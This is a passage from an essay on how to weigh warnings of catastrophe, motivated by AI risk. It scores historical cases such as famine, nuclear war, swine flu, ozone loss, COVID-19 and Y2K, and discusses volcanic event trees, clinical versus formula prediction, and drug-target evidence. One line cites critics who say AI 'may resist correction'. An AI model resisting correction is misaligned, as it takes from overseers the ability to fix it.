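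These authors disagreed mainly about whether people would make the effort required. McPherson thought most of them would accept that an early and massive effort could prevent widespread famine, and he quoted a writer who said the question was "not, 'Can we?,' but 'Will we?'" Ehrlich's argument failed on this point. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug reported in his Nobel lecture of December 1970 that India's wheat harvest had risen from a previous record of 12.3 million tons to 20 million tons. Farmers were growing dwarf wheats that yielded 20 to 25 kilos of extra grain for each kilo of nitrogen fertiliser, compared with 10 for the old varieties. India had also more than doubled its nitrogen use between the crop years 1964–65 and 1969–70.

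Some of the evidence against the forecast already existed in 1968. That October, the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of the Paddocks' book repeated the claim that poor countries could not use the results of agricultural research, because 95 per cent of the spending was in rich countries with different soils. But Mexico had been self-sufficient in wheat since 1956 and had distributed the dwarf varieties since 1961. Borlaug's team had bred them at two sites ten degrees of latitude apart, one near sea level and the other at 2,500 metres, which made the wheat insensitive to day length and able to grow in India and Pakistan. A wheat breeder could have told Ehrlich that the claim was too strong. The claim had some basis, though, because the new rice from the Philippines at first did badly in the monsoon areas of India.

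Ehrlich knew about the new crop varieties. He said it was too soon to judge them, but that even the people most involved thought they would buy a decade or two at best. This was close to a fair report of their views. Borlaug, who did more than almost anyone to refute Ehrlich's forecast, shared its main premise. He told his audience that the new crops had given humanity "a breathing space" and could feed it for three decades if governments used them fully, but that the success would not last unless people also curbed population growth.

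That premise failed too, though more slowly. Ehrlich wrote that poor countries showed no sign of moving to smaller families, and he compared people who cheered at falling birth rates to someone who takes a slightly milder day in December as a sign of spring. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, but nobody at the time could have been sure of it from a few years of data.

Some of Ehrlich's predictions are hard to score. He cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, so his prediction of ten million deaths a year did not clearly mean that things would get worse, and he admitted that the count was debatable. His claim that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate was clearer, and it was wrong, because the death rate fell.

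Some writers disputed the warnings. In September 1970 the World Socialist Movement preferred *Famine in Retreat?* to a gloomier collection of lectures from Cambridge, though its reviewer had political reasons for blaming hunger on capitalism rather than population growth. An undated paper in the World Bank's archive rejects the "apocalyptic labels" as not fitting the facts and warns that despair could lead governments to do nothing, which would help the predictions come true. Still, a careful non-specialist who read both sides around 1969 would probably have found the hazard Ehrlich described convincing and his certainty excessive. Even without knowing anything about wheat, a reader could have seen that the warning was weakest in predicting how people would respond.

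### Russell's three futures

Bertrand Russell's warning about nuclear war had the form of a proof. According to UnHerd (2021), it opens his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, though people often date it to 1961. Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly on all major weapons.

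Trainer (2005), in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, compares Russell's reasoning to that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people need a common ruler to keep them from fighting one another. Russell applied this to states. He argued that sovereign states would sooner or later go to war unless they united under a common power, and that science had made a major war fatal to civilisation.

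Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, could point to a successful forecast. In June 1945, a group of atomic scientists warned the US government in the Franck Report that using the bomb would start an arms race and that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union caught up almost exactly four years after Hiroshima. Curnow (2002), reviewing the book in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, writes that Russell was convinced a catastrophic nuclear war was highly likely within ten years unless somebody did something radical.

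Russell had much better evidence about the weapons than about how often states with such weapons go to war, because almost no evidence existed on the second question. He also overstated how far experts agreed with him. He wrote in *The Last Essay* (1967) that the next serious war was practically certain to exterminate humanity, that "all competent authorities" admitted this, and that he would not waste time proving it. But the American strategist Herman Kahn had argued at length in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a country could prepare for a nuclear war and recover from it, and Winston Churchill had told Parliament in 1955 that fear of annihilation might itself keep the peace. A reader at the time could therefore have known that informed people rejected one or the other of Russell's main premises.

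Russell's list of three futures turned out to be incomplete, because rival governments kept their weapons and avoided nuclear war. Survivors can rarely test a prediction about extinction, but they can test this one, because Russell said that a civilisation still intact in 2000 would live under a world government, and an intact civilisation without one is a counterexample.

The failure of Russell's prediction is better evidence that his probabilities were too high than that the danger was small. If "highly likely within ten years" means 70 per cent, and the risk had stayed that high, the chance of getting through the six decades after 1961 would have been 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. If the true risk was 5 per cent per decade, the chance was about 74 per cent. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the first figure but hardly any against the second, which would still be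 a frightening risk.

### Swine flu and burning oil wells

The warnings about swine flu in 1976 and the oil fires in 1991 were both based on the mechanism of a larger disaster. It was unclear whether either event would follow the same course.

In early February 1976 a recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories found that he and several others had caught a virus related to one in pigs and similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers, so it could pass from person to person. Few people under 50 had any immunity. New strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists thought another was due. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

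Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that the specialists had considered a pandemic a real possibility and privately estimated its probability at between about 2 and 20 per cent, but had never put those figures on record. The Secretary of Health's note to the budget office instead projected that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Only the Secretary's version is a warning in the sense used here, because the specialists thought a pandemic improbable.

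Critics identified the weak step at the time. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, first supported the plan and then argued for stockpiling the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. Most other countries watched and waited. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. It suspended the programme in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that struck roughly one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

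If the specialists' private estimates were right, a year without a pandemic was the most likely result, so the outcome is only weak evidence against them, though it is strong evidence against the Secretary's projection. People who later list "swine flu, 1976" as a failed warning usually blame the specialists for the failure of the Secretary's projection.

In January 1991, when people expected Iraqi troops to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Carl Sagan and Richard Turco warned that the smoke could cause a smaller version of nuclear winter. According to that theory, which they had helped develop, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes the air rise. If smoke from hundreds of burning wells rose into the stratosphere, no rain would wash it out, and it could cool much of southern Asia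 and disrupt the monsoon.

Each step was respectable physics, but nobody had measured how high the smoke from such fires would rise. On American television that month, the physicist Fred Singer told Sagan that the smoke would stay low and rain would remove it within days. In May *Nature* published simulations by the British Meteorological Office that predicted severe effects around the Gulf and little effect on the climate elsewhere. By then more than 600 wells were burning, and researchers were sampling the smoke from aircraft. They found that it stayed well below the stratosphere. Sagan later wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* that it had been pitch black at noon and temperatures had dropped around the Gulf, but that too little smoke had risen high enough to harm Asia.

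Of the failed warnings here, this one should most worry people who rely on causal arguments. Sagan and Turco were leading experts on this kind of question and their mechanism was specific, yet the outcome depended on one quantity that had not been measured. Still, a reader could have identified that quantity by asking what the experts disagreed about, and aircraft measurements settled the matter within months.

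### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere reacts with CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

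The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it.

Their evidence was good but indirect. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories. James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts suggesting that most of what industry had ever made was still in the atmosphere, though he wrote in 1973 that their presence posed no conceivable hazard. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and manufacturers emphasized this. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health.

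Over the next ten years, the danger from CFCs came to seem smaller. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that their continued use would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. As chemists revised their measurements of reaction rates, the estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and then fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40 per cent in about a decade. No model had predicted this. The models put most of the ozone loss about 40 kilometres up, but this loss was in the lower stratosphere, and far from where people used spray cans. Some scientists thought that changes in the wind had brought up air poor in ozone, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1986 Susan Solomon and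 colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which the models had left out, were releasing the chlorine that destroyed the ozone.

The three explanations made different predictions, which could be tested with measurements from aircraft. In August and September 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole. James Anderson's instruments showed that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, rose steeply where ozone fell. Neither of the rival theories predicted that. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the end of CFC production, that September, before the scientists had published their results.

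Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but the worst loss happened in a different place, by a route they hadn't foreseen, and far sooner than anyone expected. A model that leaves something out can underestimate harm as well as overestimate it. Their 1974 argument had much the same form as the one about Kuwait's smoke. Both described a known process carrying a pollutant into the stratosphere and predicted a final harm that nobody had observed. A careful reader with only those two arguments probably could not have told which would hold.

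Rowland was mainly concerned about skin cancer and damage to crops and wildlife, and people acted before most of the harm occurred. Opponents of the sceptics therefore also can't cite the case as a correct prediction of catastrophe.

### COVID-19 after two false alarms

By 2020 the public had twice heard warnings that a new respiratory virus might cause a pandemic. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003, killed nearly 800 and disappeared. The 2009 influenza did become a pandemic, but a milder one than officials had feared, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised health authorities for spreading unjustified fear.

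The alarms over SARS and the 2009 flu had ended well for different reasons. People with SARS were rarely infectious before they were visibly ill, so hospitals could stop it by isolating the sick. The 2009 virus spread worldwide but killed only a small share of those it infected. Whether this record applied in January 2020 depended on how deadly the new virus was and whether doctors could contain it.

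Evidence about its spread arrived quickly. On 17 January, when China had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, a group at Imperial College London estimated the true number from three cases detected in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. If each infection took about ten days to detect, the chance that an infected person would fly abroad in that time was 10 × 3,300 / 19 million, or about 1 in 580. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in the city. Two weeks later, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung estimated in *The Lancet* that the virus had infected about 76,000 people in Wuhan by 25 January and that the number was doubling every 6.4 days. They warned that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable.

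Some of the evidence was bad. A report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described a traveller as having infected colleagues in Germany before she had any symptoms. The researchers had not spoken to her, and she later said that she had felt ill at the time. Better studies of other patients soon showed that people could infect others before having symptoms, as the report had concluded, but for a few days this claim, the most important one, rested on unsound evidence.

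The death rate was harder to estimate, and informed critics focused on it. On 17 March the epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote that decision makers lacked reliable data. As an illustration, he gave a scenario in which 1 per cent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those died, about 10,000 people. His assumed fatality rate was low but not absurd. His assumed infection rate was further off, although there was already strong evidence about how the virus spread. More than a million Americans died. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

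In this case specific evidence should have outweighed the record, because the new data showed that the virus had already spread past the point where SARS stopped. But 15 million deaths is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Neither of the two warnings that came true here was about the end of civilisation, so they can't show how well people recognise a sound argument that such a catastrophe is coming.

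### The year 2000

For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Some people feared that this fault, the Y2K bug, would cut off electricity, empty the banks and ground aircraft. Governments and companies spent years repairing their software, the United Nations helped set up a centre to coordinate the work, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent false alarms in their missile warning systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

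Some people remember this as a false alarm and others as a disaster that engineers prevented. A quiet night was almost certain whether the danger was real and the repairs worked or there was never any danger, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and we can't tell from the outcome which account is right.

It would help to know what happened where nobody made repairs. Sceptics point out that countries that spent little on repairs had few serious failures. Defenders of the warning reply that these governments may have spent little because they faced little risk. Some had few computers, or had bought them late enough to avoid the fault, and many used American software that others had already repaired. These replies are plausible, but they imply that much of the world was never in great danger, which makes the original warning less general.

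The Y2K fault was not in dispute, because anyone could set a system's clock to one minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what broke. But testing one system at a time could not show whether thousands of simultaneous failures would bring down a society. A fair list of past warnings would record that the technical premise was correct and that nobody knows whether the faults would have caused a catastrophe if left unrepaired.

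### Prophecies that nobody made

Some entries on lists of failed warnings were never warnings of catastrophe. Sarah Guo's examples are trains and electricity, and nobody seems to have proposed a way that either could end the world. New Yorkers did fear overhead electric wires, particularly after the lineman John Feeks died tangled in them in front of a crowd in 1889. That fear was well founded, and their demand to put the wires underground was sensible.

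Other entries in the record of failed warnings misstate what experts believed. Sceptics often say that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age. *Newsweek* did run an alarming article about global cooling in 1975. But in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck found 71 scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 on where the climate was heading. Only 7 predicted cooling, while 44 predicted warming and 20 took no clear position.

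The three authors classified the papers themselves and knew which way the climate had gone, so someone else might classify a few differently. But no plausible reclassification would turn 7 papers predicting cooling and 44 predicting warming into a consensus for cooling. A list of failures that relies on old magazine covers can therefore include a prediction that most specialists had rejected at the time. The rebuttal that failed warnings also had convincing arguments depends on how often bad arguments fooled careful readers, so cases in which they fooled only journalists should not count. Ehrlich's forecast does count, because people who knew a lot about agriculture took it seriously.

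### From cases to a rate

| Warning | Mechanism | Measurements at the time | Informed critics at the time | The decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine, 1968 | Population outgrows food | Strong on population, weak on food | Most accepted the danger but thought action could avert it | Failed: harvests rose and birth rates fell |
| Nuclear ruin or world government, 1950 and 1961 | Rival states eventually fight with weapons that destroy civilisation | Strong on weapons, almost none on the chance of war | Fear could keep the peace, or a country could recover | Has failed so far: rival states have avoided nuclear war |
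| Swine flu, 1976 | A new virus spreads as in 1918 | About 230 infections at one base | Stockpile vaccine and wait | Failed: the virus died out |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Soot rises to the stratosphere and cools Asia | None of how high such smoke would rise | The smoke would stay low | Failed: the smoke stayed low |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone | CFCs in the air and reaction rates in the laboratory | Nobody had observed any loss | Held, by a route nobody had predicted |
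| COVID-19, early 2020 | The virus spreads too easily to contain | Cases abroad and doubling times | The death rate was unknown | Held |
| Y2K | Date faults stop essential systems | Tests of individual systems | Failures would be few and local | Unknown: engineers repaired the faults |

For the most part, critics of the failed warnings in this table had already named the step that later failed. But critics of the true warnings also named a doubtful step, and that step turned out to be right. Informed doubt about a step is therefore a reason to examine it, but doesn't establish that it is wrong. A more promising rule is to ask whether anybody has measured the disputed step. The Antarctic flights did that for ozone and the early case counts did it for COVID-19, while Ehrlich and Russell had no comparable evidence about how people would respond. This rule comes from seven cases whose outcomes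 were already known, so it would need testing on others.

We can't estimate a rate from the table either, because whoever chose its cases knew how they had turned out. All seven are also famous, and warnings usually become famous by failing spectacularly or by coming true. To estimate f, the share of false warnings with arguments as good as the new warning's, we need a sample that nobody picked by hand.

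In 2023 a user of the LessWrong forum was worried about AI, partly because the counterarguments seemed so poor, and wanted to know how reliable a sign poor counterarguments had been in the past. The user asked for old arguments that had seemed ridiculous but were hard to answer, each with the typical objection and the best one. People were to hide the outcome so that the user could guess it first.

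The replies contained little of what the user had asked for. Several people listed scientific theories that had turned out true or false, such as plate tectonics and cold fusion, without giving the arguments on either side. Others named social reforms that had once seemed absurd. Only a few suggested warnings of catastrophe, among them Malthus on population, Russell on nuclear war, and the fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists dismissed after doing the calculation. When the user asked what Russell's critics had said at the time, nobody could name an objection. Nobody seems to have tried since then to collect and rate such cases systematically.

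A proper study would first choose its sources. Researchers could draw a random sample of the predictions of at least a million deaths that appeared in certain newspapers, scientific journals and parliamentary hearings between 1945 and 2005. This would bring in forgotten warnings, including true ones that people ignored. For each warning, the researchers would collect the original argument and the best criticism published within, say, a year, and remove anything that reveals what happened next.

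Specialists in the subject would then rate how probable the catastrophe seemed and say which step they doubted most. A separate group, who had not seen those ratings, would record whether each warning came true, concerned a real hazard that people averted, was unfounded, or can't be scored. The share of unfounded warnings that convinced the specialists would estimate f, and the share of true warnings that convinced them would be the numerator of the likelihood ratio, with averted hazards counted separately.

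The hardest part would be hiding the outcomes from the specialists judging the warnings. Any atmospheric chemist would recognise Molina and Rowland's paper, even in disguise. The researchers could drop every case a specialist recognises, but the remaining cases would be obscure, and obscure warnings may have worse arguments than famous ones. Or they could use specialists from neighbouring fields, who would recognise fewer cases but also judge them less well. Sensible researchers would try both methods and check whether the results agree.

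A study of how convincing past warnings were would also need many more true warnings than anyone is likely to find. Suppose 5 of 50 false warnings and 8 of 10 true ones convinced the specialists. The likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If a new warning also convinced them, a prior probability of 1/52 that it was true would rise to about 14 per cent. But with samples that small, the underlying share of warnings that convince specialists could easily be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent for false warnings and from 44 to 97 per cent for true ones. The ratio could therefore be as low as 2 or as high as about 30, and the probability that the new warning was true could range from 4 to 37 per cent.

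## How do forecasters combine base rates with specific evidence, and does it work?

When a volcano becomes restless, with earthquakes, escaping gas or swelling ground, volcanologists can look up how often similar unrest ended in an eruption. Nobody has made a comparable count for warnings of catastrophe. *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) explains how to combine the record of past unrest with measurements from the volcano in question. Newhall, Hoblitt and their colleagues had already used the method at six volcanoes, including Mount St. Helens and Pinatubo.

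### From unrest to eruption

An *event tree* splits a forecast into steps. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of the outcome at its end. Newhall and Hoblitt's tree has nine steps. The first three are that the volcano becomes restless, that rising magma is the cause, and that the magma erupts. The last is that a particular resident dies.

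Their worked example is an imaginary volcano called Montaña, which has erupted eight times in 400 years. Without other evidence, the chance of an eruption in a given year is therefore 2 per cent, or odds of 8 to 392. Magma caused unrest before all eight eruptions, but also on eight occasions when no eruption followed. The probability of such unrest is therefore 1 in a year with an eruption and 8/392 in a year without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 49. Multiplying the prior odds by 49 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the unrest raises the chance of an eruption from 2 to 50 per cent.

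With 72 false alarms instead of eight, the likelihood ratio would be only about 5.4 and the chance of an eruption would be 10 per cent. The number of false alarms affects the likelihood ratio, and the number of eruptions sets the prior.

Volcanologists also have to choose a reference class. More than half of the magma intrusions at Kilauea in Hawaii lead to an eruption, but at large volcanoes with silica-rich magma, only one or two in ten episodes of unrest do. Suppose two volcanologists disagree about which of these a restless volcano resembles, so one starts with a 20 per cent probability of eruption and the other with 60 per cent. They then receive three pieces of monitoring data and agree on the likelihood ratio for each. The ratios in this table are invented.

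| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | First volcanologist | Second volcanologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest only | – | 20% | 60% |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions rise sharply | 4 | 50% | 86% |
| Earthquakes move towards the surface | 5 | 83% | 97% |
| The ground swells faster and faster | 10 | 98% | 99.7% |

The gap between the two volcanologists' estimates shrinks from 40 percentage points to less than two. Their priors still matter, because the first volcanologist thinks a false alarm is about six times as likely as the second does, but both would tell people to leave.

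The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it probably is. Magma that rises and then stalls underground can produce all three signs, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Seismologists had methods for weighting precursors that depend on one another, but Newhall and Hoblitt expected them to become especially useful only once there was a large worldwide database of volcanic unrest.

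Warner Marzocchi and colleagues later developed a fully Bayesian version of the event tree, which anyone can run with their program BET_EF, as *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* notes. In simplified form, the user enters a best guess m for each step and says how many past cases, n, that guess is worth. If the event then followed in s of t recorded episodes, the estimate is

(nm + s) / (n + t)

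Laplace's rule of succession is the special case in which the initial guess, m, is one half and its weight, n, is two cases. If the initial guess is instead 20 per cent and is given the weight of five cases, the estimate is 47 per cent after six eruptions in ten episodes. After 60 eruptions in 100 episodes it is 58 per cent, and the initial guess has little effect.

In BET_EF, experts decide in advance which values of each measurement are clearly normal and which are clearly abnormal. As readings become more abnormal, the program gives more weight to an estimate from the monitoring data and less to one from the volcano's long-term record. If the estimate from the record is 5 per cent and the estimate from monitoring is 60 per cent, the combined estimate is 19 per cent when monitoring has a quarter of the weight and 46 per cent when it has three quarters. When monitoring has full weight, the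 long-term record no longer affects the result.

Volcanologists still rely on judgement. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples, the only observations from before an eruption are descriptions in chronicles from 1538. A team of about 30 experts therefore spent five years on an exercise to make the choices the program needs. The US Geological Survey's disaster team also adjusts the weight it gives each kind of data. According to *Use of Bayesian event trees in semi-quantitative volcano eruption forecasting*, that weight depends on how good the monitoring is and how well people know the volcano's history.

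### Three volcanoes

In July 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to throw out steam and old rock. Some scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that new magma was close to the surface. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted that the explosions were only steam. Officials remembered that an eruption on the neighbouring island of Martinique had killed about 28,000 people in 1902, and in August they evacuated more than 70,000 people for several months. No magma erupted, and other scientists concluded that the glass was not fresh.

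The evacuation may still have been reasonable. In a worldwide catalogue from 1994, about 40 per cent of recorded steam explosions were associated with an eruption of magma, and Newhall and Hoblitt think the true figure is higher. Nobody had that catalogue in 1976, but someone who gave a major eruption a 40 per cent chance would still have expected no such eruption 60 per cent of the time. The mistake about the glass is a better reason for criticism than the absence of a major eruption, because people could have caught that error in the specific evidence at the time.

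False alarms also change how people respond to later warnings. Newhall and Hoblitt write that if no eruption immediately follows an evacuation, people go home and are unlikely to leave again even when the signs get worse, as was happening at Tungurahua in Ecuador when they wrote. Those residents were reasoning from failed warnings. A quiet month is some evidence about the volcano, but it can't cancel out signs that appear afterwards.

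Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia had shown signs of unrest for about a year when it erupted on 13 November 1985. The eruption was moderate. Worldwide, only about a quarter of such eruptions produce mudflows, but Ruiz had an ice cap that hot rock could melt, and mudflows had buried the site of Armero in 1845. In October, geologists published a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of mudflows. Officials did not evacuate the town, partly because they feared the consequences of a false alarm. The mudflows took more than two hours to reach Armero and killed over 20,000 people.

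An event tree has a step for this kind of failure. Newhall and Hoblitt imagine Juan, who lives 10 kilometres from Montaña and wants to know how dangerous it is to stay. His chance of dying in a pyroclastic flow, a fast-moving avalanche of hot gas and rock, from an eruption about as large as the one at Ruiz is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.001

That is similar to a logger's yearly risk of death. The last 0.5 is the chance that no warning reaches Juan in time, which evidence about the magma can't establish. Newhall and Hoblitt suggest estimating it from the scientific team's past performance and from how earlier evacuations went in the same culture and political setting.

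Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had not erupted for about 500 years when it became restless in 1991, so nobody had a written record of its behaviour. Philippine and American scientists set up instruments and studied old deposits, which showed that its past eruptions had been large. In the second half of May its sulphur dioxide emissions rose about tenfold and then dropped sharply. The scientists suspected that something was trapping the gas, which would let pressure build up. Officials moved people away in stages, including about 15,000 from an American air base on 10 June. Five days later Pinatubo produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. It killed several hundred people, but scientists from both countries later estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives.

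Pinatubo is a good example of specific evidence outweighing a thin record, but these three crises are famous, so they don't show how often volcanologists are right. Newhall and Hoblitt report "mostly positive results", but that is their own assessment, not a score. They admit that practically none of the estimates at Mount St. Helens would be statistically defensible, and that they could change a final result more than tenfold by deliberately choosing high or low assumptions. Officials and loggers there wanted the numbers anyway, because their own guesses would have been worse. *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees* says that event trees also help scientists reach consensus, although a group can agree on a wrong number.

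They also warn that unnecessary branches can make an estimate too low. A forecaster who splits a nearly certain event into ten steps and cautiously gives each a 90 per cent chance will estimate the event's probability at only 35 per cent. Dividing an argument about AI into many steps can make catastrophe seem unlikely in the same way, even if the forecaster has no reason to doubt most of the steps.

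### The professor's broken leg

Event trees depend on expert judgement at almost every step, and psychologists have spent decades comparing such judgement with fixed rules. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl call a prediction *clinical* if somebody weighs the data informally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues, and *mechanical* if it comes from an equation or another fixed procedure.

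Paul Meehl described the best case for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90 per cent. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist should now abandon the equation's prediction. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the equation, but a doctor can easily confirm one, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. The fracture makes the professor's introversion almost irrelevant, much as an orbit calculation makes the record of withdrawn asteroid alerts almost irrelevant.

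In a 1989 review in *Science*, however, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula saw too many "broken legs", or exceptions, and made more wrong corrections than right ones. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right. If a clinician overrules 30 of them, including 10 that were wrong, he corrects 10 errors but introduces 20, so the score drops to 70. If he overrules only five, including four that were wrong, the score rises to 83.

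Critics of the argument from failed warnings in effect treat AI's unusual features like the professor's broken leg, as specific evidence that should override the base rate. They say, for example, that AI is smarter than any earlier technology and may resist correction. Researchers can confirm some of these features, but they have no record of what usually follows from them, as the sociologist does for broken legs. So Robin Hanson's demand for "concrete reasons" to treat AI as an exception is reasonable on this point.

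The research on broken-leg cases is a reason to distrust large jumps in probability. But we can't use it to decide how probable a disaster must be before we act. As with the fire alarm, a fairly low probability may be enough.

### Formulas, clinicians and sales managers

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinical prediction, which relies on judgement, with mechanical prediction, which uses a formula. The studies covered questions such as diagnosis and whether a prisoner would reoffend. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally good. The clinicians'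 experience made no clear difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

The formulas that beat the clinicians in these studies include facts about the individual, such as test scores and symptoms. They are fixed ways of combining specific evidence, not base rates, so the results don't prove that the outside view beats the inside view. Similarly, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but seem to be less good at combining it into a decision.

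An event tree mostly separates interpreting the evidence from combining the probabilities. Volcanologists decide what the gas readings mean, and the forecast comes from multiplying the probabilities along the tree's branches. A reader of a long essay about AI does both in her head, usually without writing down any numbers.

We also have evidence about which human corrections help. In many companies, a computer forecasts each product's sales from past sales, and managers then adjust the forecast if they know about something unusual, such as a promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts less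 accurate.

A plausible reason is that managers need definite news to change a forecast by half, but may change it by 3 per cent only because they feel they should do something. If so, the large adjustments were more often based on evidence that justified a change. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

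These results suggest that someone with detailed knowledge should have a specific reason for departing from the record, and should check whether her errors usually go the same way. They don't support always deferring to the record. The sales managers erred upwards because they hoped for high sales. We can't infer which way people err about AI, since some have reasons to exaggerate the danger and others to play it down. Sales managers also find out within weeks or months whether an adjustment was right, so the companies could in principle identify which managers' adjustments were worth keeping.

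### What is evidence about a mechanism worth?

Drug development directly measures how much causal evidence improves a prediction. A company usually begins with a target, such as a protein it thinks plays a part in a disease, and looks for a drug that acts on it. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, note that companies vet candidates thoroughly for activity against the disease before early clinical trials, yet only 10 per cent of those that enter trials win approval. Because drugs that reach trials typically have a plausible mechanism and encouraging laboratory results, a plausible mechanism can't distinguish the ones that succeed from the ones that fail.

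Human genetics can separate them to some extent. If people who inherit a certain version of a gene are more likely to have a disease, that is evidence from humans that the gene helps to cause it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched a database of drug programmes with databases of genetic associations. They examined 13,022 pairings of a drug target with a disease that had reached at least the first phase of trials. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to go from there to an approved drug.

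It is tempting to put 2.6 into Bayes' rule, but it is not a likelihood ratio. Minikel and colleagues calculated *relative success*, which is the success rate with genetic support divided by the success rate without it:

relative success = P(success | support) / P(success | no support)

A likelihood ratio has the conditions the other way round:

likelihood ratio = P(support | success) / P(support | failure)

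Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmes succeed and 50 have genetic support, which is close to the 4.8 per cent that Minikel and colleagues found among active pairings in trials. With a relative success of 2.6, about 24 per cent of supported programmes succeed, compared with 9 per cent of the others. About 12 of the 100 successes therefore have support, as do about 38 of the 900 failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.120 / 0.042, or about 2.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio gives odds of about 0.32, which is the same 24 per cent probability.

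The two ratios are close here only because both success and genetic support are rare. With other invented rates, the same relative success can mean very different things:

| Programmes that succeed | Programmes with support | Relative success | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.6 | 6.1 |

In the second row, half of all programmes have support, so learning that one of them does shouldn't change its probability of success much. Relative success also can't be applied to every prior. Multiplying a drug's 60 per cent chance of success by 2.6, for example, would give 156 per cent.

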